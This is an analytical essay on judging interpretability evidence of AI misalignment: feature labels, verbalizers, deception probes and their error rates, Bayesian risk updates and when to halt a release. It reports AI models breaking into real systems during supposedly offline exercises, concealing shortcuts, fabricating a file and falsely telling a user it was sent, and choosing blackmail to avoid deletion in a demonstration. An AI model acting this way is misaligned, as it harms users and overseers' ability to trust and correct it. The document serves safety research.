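A verbalizer can also invent things in subtler ways. It may draw on its own knowledge instead of the target's activations, as results in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) suggest. It may also work out roughly what the model was reading or writing and rephrase it, which is called *text inversion*. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as the usual objection to such methods. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites work by Anurin that found the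 released autoencoders largely summarised their input.

Rephrasing is especially troublesome when the text already sounds like an excuse. Anthropic ran into this problem while investigating four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. Its investigators paused the transcript of one model, Claude Mythos 5, at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. They then ran a verbalizer on the answers that described everything as harmless and simulated. In 103 of 2,430 answers, about 4%, the verbalizer repeatedly produced phrases like "building a justification for continuing". Those phrases sound like bad faith, but Anthropic acknowledges that the verbalizer may only have described the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

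For a second model, Anthropic searched for the same signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and chose to stop, and found no reliable signal. This control is weaker than it seems, because a model that has decided to stop is not writing a justification for continuing, so the innocent explanation also predicts no signal. A better control keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* does this by giving the same prompt to models fine-tuned to hint at different secret words without ever saying them. A verbalizer that names the right word for each model cannot have taken it from the prompt, though it might still guess from the hints.

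The other safeguard is *agreement between independent tools*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend confirming findings with a second method. But the tools are only partly independent, because they read the same activations and Anthropic made the verbalizer for Mythos Preview from an earlier version of that model. They also do not always agree. A probe for test awareness correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. In one episode, the verbalizer indicated that Mythos Preview was reasoning about how it would be graded, but no sparse autoencoder feature did. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the autoencoder was too small. That may be correct, but a second tool tests a finding only if a conflicting result would count against it.

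### A single episode or a faulty task

Sometimes the feature is active because the task is broken. During training, Mythos Preview once had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a tool for doing so. It emptied the files instead, and while it was considering this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Researchers can test this explanation by fixing the task and rerunning it. If the odd behaviour and the feature's activity both disappear, there is little reason to suspect a goal behind them. Even if the cause is innocent, continued training can do harm. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

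When behaviour recurs across tasks, researchers can try to trace it to training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English questions in other languages. In one case the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, and it still did so when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions also referred to the foreign language well before the model used it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples.

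Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's training data for phrases and commands characteristic of some of its aggressive actions, and found data that had reinforced closely related behaviour. It struggled to connect the changes in behaviour to particular features, because a feature's effect often shifted during training. Finding the source of a tendency doesn't show how far it extends, and it doesn't rule out a misaligned objective, which would also come from training. The innocent explanation becomes convincing when removing the data also removes the behaviour in situations unlike those in the data.

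### Which explanations survive in the hypothetical case

In the opening hypothetical, the "concealing intentions from overseers" feature is active during safety research but not during web work. The table shows how well each explanation fits this pattern and what the researcher's team could do next.

| Explanation | How it fares so far | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Survives easily, since safety research often discusses oversight and web pages rarely do | Have the model summarise papers on deception with nothing at stake |
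| Character | Survives if the research involves writing lines for deceptive AIs | Look at research tasks with no role to play, such as statistics |
| Suspected test | Survives, since safety tasks resemble safety tests | Use requests from real projects and remove signs of a test |
| Brake | Survives, since a working brake would be consistent with sound research | Steer in both directions alongside control directions |
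| Wrong or broad label | Survives, since the label may fit only some of the feature's uses | Predict its activity on new passages about secrecy and about oversight |
| Invented description | Does not apply to the feature, only to a verbalizer's account of it | Compare models that differ internally on the same text |
| Single episode or faulty task | A single episode is out, but a flaw shared by many training tasks is not | Search the training data for safety tasks that reward concealment |

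Her comparison rules out almost none of the innocent explanations, because it changes the topic, the stakes and the resemblance to a test at once. A team that searched through thousands of features could also have found such a pattern by chance. At this stage the topic is the most likely explanation, and it is easy to test.

Suppose, however, that the feature stayed inactive when the model summarised papers on deception but became active when it designed monitoring software for its own successors, even when real users asked for it. Suppose also that turning the feature up produced monitors that missed more sabotage, that turning up control directions did not, and that the team could predict from the feature's activity which monitors would have gaps. It would then be hard to argue that the feature only reflected the topic, a character or a suspected test, acted as a brake, or had been mislabelled.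 Faulty training might have been the origin, but the model would still have a disposition to weaken oversight. The team would need to find the same purpose in other situations before calling it a standing objective.

### When the innocent explanation is too convenient

A team three weeks from a release has a reason to prefer any of these explanations, and when one fails it can move on to the next. The security incidents show how a developer can accept an innocent explanation too soon. On July 30, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures. By its account, the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as their written reasoning regularly stated. In its later assessment, Anthropic judged that it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs.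 Anthropic was hurrying to disclose the incidents, not to release a model, but a launch date would leave just as little time for checking.

The later tests could have refuted the innocent account. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its transcript one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated in its reasoning that the systems were real for about 1% of its actions. The investigators then reran the incident from just before the model committed to uploading a malicious software package to a public repository, and made the surroundings look more real. The share of runs in which the model stated that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. If the model had attacked only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening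 that belief should have made attacks rarer.

The belief had some effect, since bluntly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. For 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning called the environment simulated, interpretability descriptions suggested that the model registered it as real, though Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own. Anthropic attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Even so, it cited the incidents when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

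Anthropic had offered a similar innocent explanation for Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as "fairly confident" that the model's concerning behaviours were attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means, not to pursue a hidden goal, but says it is hard to know the difference. The explanation fits the model's search for credentials, which served the user's request. It fits less well with the rare episodes in which early versions hid what they had done, because hiding a shortcut doesn't help finish the task, although it might help satisfy a grader. Anthropic could test whether the model hides shortcuts for that reason by telling it that nobody will grade the result and checking whether it still hides them.

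## How much a finding should raise the estimated risk

Researchers can rarely rule out every innocent explanation, so a developer will usually have to act on a finding that might be a false alarm. How seriously to take it depends on how probable misalignment was beforehand, and on how much more often the finding turns up in misaligned models than in sound ones. Bayes' rule combines these quantities:

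$$\frac{P(M\mid F)}{P(\text{not }M\mid F)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(F\mid M)}{P(F\mid \text{not }M)}$$

Here $M$ means that the model has a misaligned objective and $F$ means that researchers obtained the finding. Under the rule, the odds of misalignment after the finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the model is misaligned than if it is not.

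Suppose 2% of models like the one being tested are misaligned, and an interpretability method flags 95% of misaligned models and 1% of sound ones. Among 1,000 such models, it would flag 19 of the 20 misaligned ones and about 10 of the 980 sound ones, so a flagged model would have about a 66% chance of being misaligned. If the method flagged 10% of sound models instead, it would flag 98 of them, and the chance would fall to about 16%.

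### Searching many features

The 1% false-alarm rate assumes that the team checked one thing it had chosen in advance. But a sparse autoencoder produces thousands or millions of features, and a researcher who browses them will naturally report the one that looks worst. Suppose a team searches 1,000 features in an aligned model, and each has a 0.1% chance of looking suspicious by accident. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one feature looks suspicious is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Even if a misaligned model produced a suspicious feature 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.5, and the finding would raise the probability of misalignment from 2% to about 3%.

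The team could keep the overall false-alarm rate near 1% by setting a stricter standard, under which each feature has no more than a 0.001% chance of looking damning by accident. The team could also count the damning features, since a sound model in this example would have five or more only about 0.4% of the time. However, features that respond to the same topic tend to be active together, so five damning features may have a single accidental cause.

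A better remedy is to pick the feature on one set of transcripts and test it on another. If the new test had a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, passing it would raise the probability from 3% to about 74%. Using new transcripts rules out coincidences, but a feature with a misleading label will look just as much like evidence of misalignment in the second test. The researcher in the hypothetical should therefore report how many features her team examined before it noticed this one, and should not treat a successful retest as proof that the label is right.

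### Measured error rates

The best available error rates come from probes for deception. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported at least 96% detection with 1% false alarms, close to the optimistic numbers above. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the alarm threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the described method scored whole responses. Correcting this lowered detection to 73.2%. With a 2% prior, the correction lowers the probability after an alarm only from 66% to 60%, because the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate.

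The false-alarm rate is also harder to trust. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds so that 1% of responses to ordinary requests triggered an alarm, but an auditor asks pointed questions about hidden goals, and the model's internal activity may be quite different when it answers those honestly. They tested the probes on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One used feminine word endings when translating a user's sentence into French because it believed the user was a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

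They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a probe's detection rate and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The 2025 probe design had a median score of 0.85 on models instructed to lie but only 0.52 on the trained models. A new probe, which reads activations while the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 means that the detection rate is 30 percentage points higher than the false alarm rate. The two rates could be 31% and 1%, a likelihood ratio of 31, or 90% and 60%, a ratio of 1.5. A developer therefore cannot work out from balanced accuracy alone how much an alarm should raise the estimated risk.

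*Telling FIBS* reports much better results, partly on the same kinds of models. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, trained larger probes on about 163,000 labelled transcripts and tested them on eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. Their main measure was *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for five of the models and 0.63 for the worst, a model that deliberately does badly at maths. The researchers suspect that this model did not believe it had the goal when asked. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour.

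These results are encouraging, but the team kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning. Simply measuring how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had been truthful also matched the probe's median AUROC of 0.91.

The eighth model makes the likelihood ratio look especially unstable. The researchers had trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the lies when the model denied this goal to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% when it denied the goal to free users, which is no more than the false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that may not believe it has the goal. The table shows how much an alarm would raise a 2% prior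 if each of these rates applied to the model under investigation.

| Test | Detection | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe, as first reported | 96% | 1% | 96 | 66% |
| 2025 probe, corrected | 73% | 1% | 73 | 60% |
| Bird Labs model, business customers | 94% | 2% | 47 | 49% |
| Bird Labs model, free users | 2% | 2% | 1 | 2% |

On more realistic tasks, a probe with a good overall score can still perform poorly at strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday errands under various kinds of pressure. In one, an agent could not forward a return label because the file was unreadable, so it wrote its own file under the original name, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the label. A probe for false claims like this one had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the 37 deceptive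 runs when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

Dividing these numbers would not give a likelihood ratio, because Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run but false alarms per turn. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would produce an alarm in about 15% of honest runs. The high AUROC suggests that the alarms cluster in fewer runs than that. In addition, the probe read a different model's activations as that model processed the transcripts, so the result provides little evidence about what was happening inside the agents that deceived.

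Some probes give reversed results in new settings. After a lie-detection contest in July 2026, the research group EleutherAI tested five simple probes on a wide range of datasets. Each probe scored lies below honest answers on at least one dataset. On those datasets, an alarm would probably have a likelihood ratio below 1, so it should *lower* the estimated risk. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), an analysis of 2,000 probes, also casts doubt on a universal deception detector. On one dataset, matching the probe to the type of deception raised the score from 0.374, worse than guessing, to 0.697, but this is little help to a developer who does not know which type to look for.

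### Why the likelihood ratio is mostly unknown

Researchers induced nearly all the lies in these tests by instructing models to lie, training them to lie or putting them under pressure. To estimate the likelihood ratio for a release decision, a developer would need to know how often the finding occurs in models with real misaligned objectives, and nobody has a collection of such models. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers also lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence.

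Role-play is one reason a response scored as dishonest may not reflect an intention to deceive. In a test that Smith and colleagues examined, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions ("I snap to attention") and assured him that everything was secure, which counts as dishonest in the test. But when the researchers asked Gemini who would probably write prompts like those in the test, it often named an AI safety researcher. If Gemini was knowingly writing fiction, it may have had no intention to deceive that a probe could detect.

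A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, though it readily dropped roles like that of the Secret Service agent when told to stop role-playing. They think the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, its claim was sincere, and a detector that correctly raised no alarm would be marked as having missed a lie. Labelling errors like these can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

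Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by using only lies that the model admits to in its written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues did so, but they acknowledge that this choice favours detectors that read the reasoning. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets that depend on such evidence therefore contain only lies that some method can already catch, and they may miss a misaligned model's most dangerous lies. Transcripts of models instructed to deceive are simpler data, but participants at a workshop described in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* judged them too easy or too unrealistic to be informative.

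A model may also have a misaligned objective without lying in any of the conversations that researchers test. Cooney and colleagues think developers could train a model that has a bad goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The better probes in *Telling FIBS* do not overturn this conclusion, because their success with the Bird Labs model depended on which customer the model was talking to. For now, a developer should do the calculation with a range of likelihood ratios, including values close to 1.

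### Two tools that share errors

Agreement from a second tool can strengthen a finding. If two tools each detect 95% of misaligned models and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, and their errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 90. Alarms from both would raise a 2% prior probability of misalignment to about 65%, compared with 16% for one alarm.

When the tools share errors, the second ratio has to take the first alarm into account:

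$$\frac{P(A_1,A_2\mid M)}{P(A_1,A_2\mid \text{not }M)}=\frac{P(A_1\mid M)}{P(A_1\mid \text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(A_2\mid A_1,M)}{P(A_2\mid A_1,\text{not }M)}$$

Suppose the second tool also flags 80% of the sound models that the first wrongly flags. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, and the probability rises from 16% to 19%. Zhong and colleagues prove the same principle for their benchmark, where a tool can help only by giving the auditor new information.

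Related systems can have many errors in common. When EleutherAI tested two language models on a set of trivia questions, a model typically failed on about 23% of them, but when one model failed on a question, the other also failed about 96% of the time. EleutherAI attributes such overlap to similar training data. Nobody has measured the overlap between interpretability tools this way, but anything that activates a concept for a harmless reason can cause a false alarm in every tool that reads the same activations.

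In its study of the four security incidents, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder together with a *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Anthropic treats agreement between the two as meaningful evidence that the activations encode a concept, but it concluded only that the results "weakly" suggested a mismatch between Mythos 5's statements and its internal state. It put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It also noted that drawing more answers from the same points in a transcript would add little precision, because the answers are highly correlated. A hundred alarms from one run may therefore justify raising the estimated risk only slightly more than a single alarm would.

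### Why experts start from different priors

For some risks, a developer can estimate the prior by counting incidents. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the search found only the four known incidents, which involved seven runs. If the first pass caught every serious case, a flag made an incident about 52 times more probable. But serious incidents were so rare that they still appeared in fewer than one in a million flagged transcripts.

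Nobody can count misaligned models in this way, so experts rely on arguments about how training shapes goals and on analogies with planted objectives. Smith and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, the evidence may not determine what beliefs and goals current models have. Experts may also mean different things by "misaligned". Someone who includes the recklessness that Anthropic found will start with a much higher probability than someone who requires a standing objective. Agreeing on a definition would remove some of this disagreement, but experts would still disagree about what training tends to produce.

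The table shows how much the same finding changes different priors. It uses the likelihood ratios from the earlier examples: the search through 1,000 features, the method with 10% false alarms, and the method with 1%.

| Prior | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 9.5 | Ratio of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 2% | 3% | 16% | 66% |
| 20% | 27% | 70% | 96% |

Experts who agree on a tool's error rates can still disagree about whether a model is probably misaligned. Only very strong evidence would bring their estimates close together.

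### When the risk justifies a halt

A developer does not need to think that a model is *probably* misaligned before halting it. Let $p$ be the probability of misalignment after the finding, $C$ the cost of a halt, and $L$ the expected loss that the halt would avoid if the model is misaligned. A halt is worthwhile when

$$pL > C,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If deploying a misaligned model would do 20 times as much harm as halting, a halt is justified when the probability of misalignment is above 5%, so a 16% probability is enough and a 3% probability is not. A developer that halts at 16% would have to accept that about five out of six such halts stop a sound model.

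The threshold depends heavily on the ratio of the loss a halt would prevent to the cost of halting. If the halt would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 10%. If it would prevent a loss 1,000 times the cost, the threshold is 0.1%, and a 2% prior justifies a halt without any interpretability finding.

Whether a finding should change someone's decision also depends on their prior. If the threshold for favouring a halt is a 5% risk, someone with a 0.1% prior would need a likelihood ratio of about 53 to reach it, and someone with a 2% prior would need about 2.6. Someone with a 20% prior should already favour a halt. An internal finding of moderate strength therefore matters most to people who were already somewhat worried, but not enough to act.

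### What a short delay is worth

A short delay costs less than a full stop and gives the team time to learn more, so it makes sense at a lower probability. To illustrate, let a halt cost 1 unit, releasing a misaligned model 20 units, and a short delay 0.1 units. During the delay, the team runs a new test that catches 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, with errors unrelated to those behind the original finding. If the team halts after a bad result and releases after a good one, the expected cost of the delay option is

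$$0.1 + p(0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times 20) + (1-p)(0.1\times 1).$$

The table compares the options for the three probabilities from the earlier examples. At 66%, the developer should halt whatever the test result, so waiting for it only adds to the cost.

| Probability of misalignment | Release now | Halt now | Delay and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 16% | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
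| 66% | 13.20 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

With these numbers, delaying is better than either releasing or halting immediately when the probability is between about 1.2% and 29%. At both 3% and 16%, the information from the test is worth more than 0.4 units, about four times the loss from the delay. The 2% prior is also above 1.2%, so some testing before release would be worthwhile even without a suspicious finding. The calculation assumes that the model can do no harm during the delay, which may be false if the company's own staff are already using it.

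The benefit also disappears if the new test repeats the old one's errors. Suppose it wrongly flags 80% of the sound models that the old test wrongly flagged. A bad result would then raise a 3% probability only to 3.4%, which is still too low to justify a halt, and a good result would lower a 16% probability only to about 9%, which is still high enough to justify a halt. Waiting for the new test would be a waste of time because neither result would change the decision.

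Repeating a test until the model passes is as misleading as searching features until one looks bad. If each test misses 10% of misaligned models and the misses are independent, a misaligned model has about a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven attempts. The team should decide in advance which tests to run and which results would stop the release.

Good tests can take longer than a launch schedule allows. Anthropic changed its account of the security incidents only after a longer investigation, and it has since given METR, an independent evaluator, an initial eight weeks to investigate them further. The team in the hypothetical has three weeks until its release.

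## Whether internal evidence can persuade without bad behaviour

A probability estimate can stop a release only if the people in charge believe it. The executives in the hypothetical have a product that has passed every test they understand. If the researcher tells them the risk of misalignment has risen from 2% to 16%, they will probably ask what the model has done wrong.

In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that an internal finding alone probably wouldn't persuade most decision-makers to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model. Evidence is *legible* if people outside the research team can understand and check it, and Greenblatt thinks legible evidence has to rest at least partly on bad behaviour that many people can understand.

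In Greenblatt's main example, an extreme one, researchers train an extra component of a model to report the model's knowledge faithfully. The component reports that an action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but no human can see how the action would cause harm, even after hearing an explanation. Greenblatt thinks this report would not trigger a strong response even if theory and experiments supported the method extremely well. He expects the same of a deception probe that becomes more active when researchers offer a model a fake chance to escape. This second case is close to what the team in the hypothetical has found.

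If he is right, legible evidence will run out as models improve. Researchers hope to extend human understanding through *debate*, in which AI systems criticise each other's claims in front of a human judge. But a misaligned model could take an action too subtle for even a good debate to explain, and so leave no legible evidence.

Greenblatt still sees several uses for internal tools. Researchers can use them to find an input that makes the model do something plainly bad. If a model has already sabotaged some research, the tools can provide moderate evidence that it did so because of a dangerous goal. Employees who believe a finding can take precautions that require little effort. A finding can also trigger a commitment a company has already made, perhaps through a binding contract that works as a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. Such a contract would still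 require persuasion, but executives might accept a method more readily before it has produced evidence against their own product.

### Amodei's hope for a smoking gun

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects more from internal evidence. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argues that because people cannot see inside models, they struggle to find definitive evidence of danger, which makes it hard to rally support for addressing the risk. He sympathises both with people who find theoretical arguments about deceptive AI convincing and with those who find them laughable. He considers behaviour an unreliable guide to deception, and compares testing a model by talking to it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

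Amodei doubts that companies could slow down, even within democratic countries, because AI is so valuable. But he thinks truly compelling evidence of danger would make a slowdown "just barely possible", and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence.

Greenblatt has cited the essay, which came out after his post, as an example of someone disagreeing with him. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the two views could be reconciled if researchers used what they learned about the model from interpretability to produce bad behaviour. Amodei does not say whether he has this in mind. He mainly explains why behavioural tests might miss a deceptive model. He doesn't answer Greenblatt's question of why someone who laughs at theoretical arguments would accept a claim about activations.

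Amodei also wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in real-world use. Since then, Claude models have broken into real computer systems in the four incidents described earlier, so executives now have some alarming behaviour to consider. But Anthropic did not trace the break-ins to a hidden goal. When people agree on what a model did but disagree about why, internal evidence has the supporting role that Greenblatt grants it.

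### Turning a finding into behaviour

Several people replied to Greenblatt that a good internal finding would soon lead to external evidence as well. One argued in the comments on his post that if a deception probe works well enough, researchers can investigate each alarm until they have either evidence that others can readily understand or proof that the alarm was false. Another pointed to researchers who had worked out from an image classifier's internals that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make the classifier mistake it for a shark, a result anyone could check.

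The team in the hypothetical could do something similar with the monitoring software that the model writes for its successors. It could request twenty programs, use the feature to predict which ones have gaps, and have an engineer who knows nothing about features check them all. If the predictions were right, the executives would have faulty software to look at.

How researchers find bad behaviour affects how strongly it suggests misalignment. Greenblatt warns that enough optimisation pressure might make any model look misaligned. Suppose an aligned model does something terrible by accident on one prompt in 100,000. A team that tries a million independent prompts will almost certainly see it happen ($1-0.99999^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is more than 99.99%). A misaligned model would probably fail the same search, so the failure hardly distinguishes the two. Automated searches can provide even weaker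 evidence, because they revise a prompt repeatedly until the model fails, and the final prompt may be one that no user would write.

A sceptical executive will understand this objection immediately, even without understanding the feature. The team should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance, report all of them, and run the same search on a comparison model. The twenty programs are much better evidence than one failure in a million, because the team used the internal finding to decide where to look.

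However, this approach may fail when the team needs it most. A model might misbehave only in circumstances that researchers cannot stage, or it might recognise that a test is staged and behave well. The team would then have an internal finding but no test showing misbehaviour, and executives would trust the tests over the finding.

### A signal with a proven record

People sometimes act on signals they cannot interpret themselves. One commenter compared internal findings to EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which can lead doctors to intervene even when the patient has no outward symptoms. Doctors trust the recordings because enough evidence links certain patterns to later medical problems. Researchers might likewise link a probe's alarms to misbehaviour that humans can understand in today's models, then rely on the probe alone when models become too advanced for humans to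 understand. The commenter was only mildly optimistic that researchers would find a strong link, and added that a decision-maker who did not want to find misalignment could easily dismiss the signal.

The comparison is a good reply to Greenblatt's claim that even an extremely well-supported method would not persuade people. But medicine can draw on many patients whose later health is known, whereas developers have few models and often cannot tell whether they are misaligned. Suppose a detector has examined 30 models and made no mistakes: it flagged all ten that proved misaligned and none of the 20 that proved sound. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ sound models, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is

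$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 20 sound models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%. By the same reasoning, the detection rate could be as low as 74%. With both pessimistic values, the likelihood ratio is about 5, and an alarm raises the probability of misalignment from 2% to about 10%. That exceeds the 5% threshold for a halt in the earlier example, but executives would still hear that the model is probably fine. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would require the detector to clear about 300 sound models without a mistake.

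Counting transcripts instead of models would give much larger numbers, but it would show only that the detector can identify deceptive episodes, not a standing objective. It is also hard to establish that a model "proved sound". In a later post on alignment assessments, Redwood Research was unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year from then.

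A convincing record would have to include misbehaviour that nobody planted. The developer would need to set the alarm threshold in advance and log each alarm before anyone knew what the model had done, preferably with an outside organisation holding the log. Greenblatt accepts that internal evidence would be more convincing if it detected misbehaviour that people had already found by other means, without known false alarms. He thinks the effect might be small unless this happened many times in models that companies actually use. Even then, a record built on weaker models might not apply to stronger ones, and Amodei warns that a developer can make the signal unreliable by training on it.

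Another participant wondered whether people discount internal evidence today mainly because the tools are finicky. The participant thought decision-makers might learn to trust better tools, but perhaps too late to matter.

### Persuasive evidence and strong evidence

One critic thought Greenblatt was probably right but had asserted his claim more than argued for it, and suggested studying how societies came to act on other dangers, such as tobacco and the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer. Greenblatt had thought his example made the point obvious, but conceded that he should have spelled out the argument. Governments acted on CFCs even though people could detect the damage only with instruments, which seems to count against him. But independent scientists could repeat those measurements, whereas outsiders usually can't access the activations of a company's unreleased model. Developers'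 responses to internal findings so far are a more direct test.

The same critic pointed out that evidence can be useful to people who want accurate beliefs even if it will never persuade the public. Evidence can also persuade the public without being much use to those people. In CivAI's live demonstration *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure*, an AI email agent learns that an executive will delete it in seven minutes, finds proof of his affair and chooses blackmail. The story is easy to follow, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do in a real office, because the model may recognise the scenario as a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have done in a similar one.

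The discussion also covered an incident in which Google's Gemini told a user to kill himself. One participant guessed that the news had changed very little. Another replied that policy people in Europe cite the incident when they argue for holding AI providers accountable. A single shocking reply is almost no evidence about whether a model has a standing objective, yet it seems to have reached policymakers more easily than any probe result would.

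Greenblatt says that even solid behavioural evidence will not necessarily suffice, and a commenter expected decision-makers to dismiss threatening text or worrying written reasoning until models "start actually doing bad things". If decision-makers wait for serious harm before acting, they will be too late to prevent it.

### What is known about audiences

No published experiment appears to have tested whether officials or the public respond differently to internal and behavioural evidence of the same danger. The closest is an online experiment that Meijuan Zhang ran with 635 Chinese adults in April 2026. According to *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), it varied whether an AI risk was visible or invisible and whether the information came from scientists, governments, AI companies or other sources. Zhang has released the raw data, but they may not answer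 the question, because an invisible risk is not necessarily one that researchers found inside a model.

Other studies compare messages rather than kinds of evidence. In late 2021, two researchers helped send emails about AI to about 7,300 US state legislators (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some emails told a story, such as one about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and others offered expert information. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with basic facts about the organisation behind the emails, and expert information did about equally well. This is mildly encouraging for technical evidence, but engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, which takes almost no effort.

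Studies of the public have had mixed results. After a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), but people who attend such events are hardly typical. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts called the results of its informal poll of Americans "very confusing". In the largest round, the arguments raised people's concern only slightly more often than they lowered it. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a study of 1,200 Americans, found that fear and a credible message made people see more risk. Showing that regulation would work seemed even more important than fear for winning support for it. If that holds for executives, the researcher should explain what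 a delay would achieve as well as why she is worried.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants also forecast what they would believe if various events happened by 2030. The researchers inferred from participants' other answers what they would believe if the events did not happen.

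| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.00% | 0.10% | 25% | 23% |
| "Evidence of misalignment" | 0.25% | 0.15% | 20% | 12% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 1.00% | 0.02% | 28% | 17% |

The sceptics expected a finding about dangerous abilities to affect them much more than evidence of misalignment. Rosenberg and colleagues note that theory rarely persuaded this group but real-world demonstrations would. This supports Greenblatt, though the numbers come from 11 people predicting their own reactions, and those predictions had not yet been tested with any model.

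The last row suggests another way to persuade executives. The sceptics expected to be far more worried if other superforecasters changed their minds. The researchers think this is probably because such a change would mean that important new information had appeared. Executives who cannot judge an internal finding may likewise rely on someone who can. The researcher in the hypothetical might therefore do better if, before taking the finding to the executives, she convinces a senior engineer whom they trust and who has no stake in interpretability.

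## What developers have done with internal findings

Anthropic has already faced milder versions of the choice in the hypothetical. During 2026, its researchers found internal signs of concealment, manipulation and knowing rule-breaking in several models, and it published many of them alongside its decisions about those models. Anthropic is probably more likely than most developers to stop a release over an internal finding, because its chief executive expects interpretability to supply the best evidence of danger. However, most of this record is the company's own account of its conduct.

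### Concealment in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

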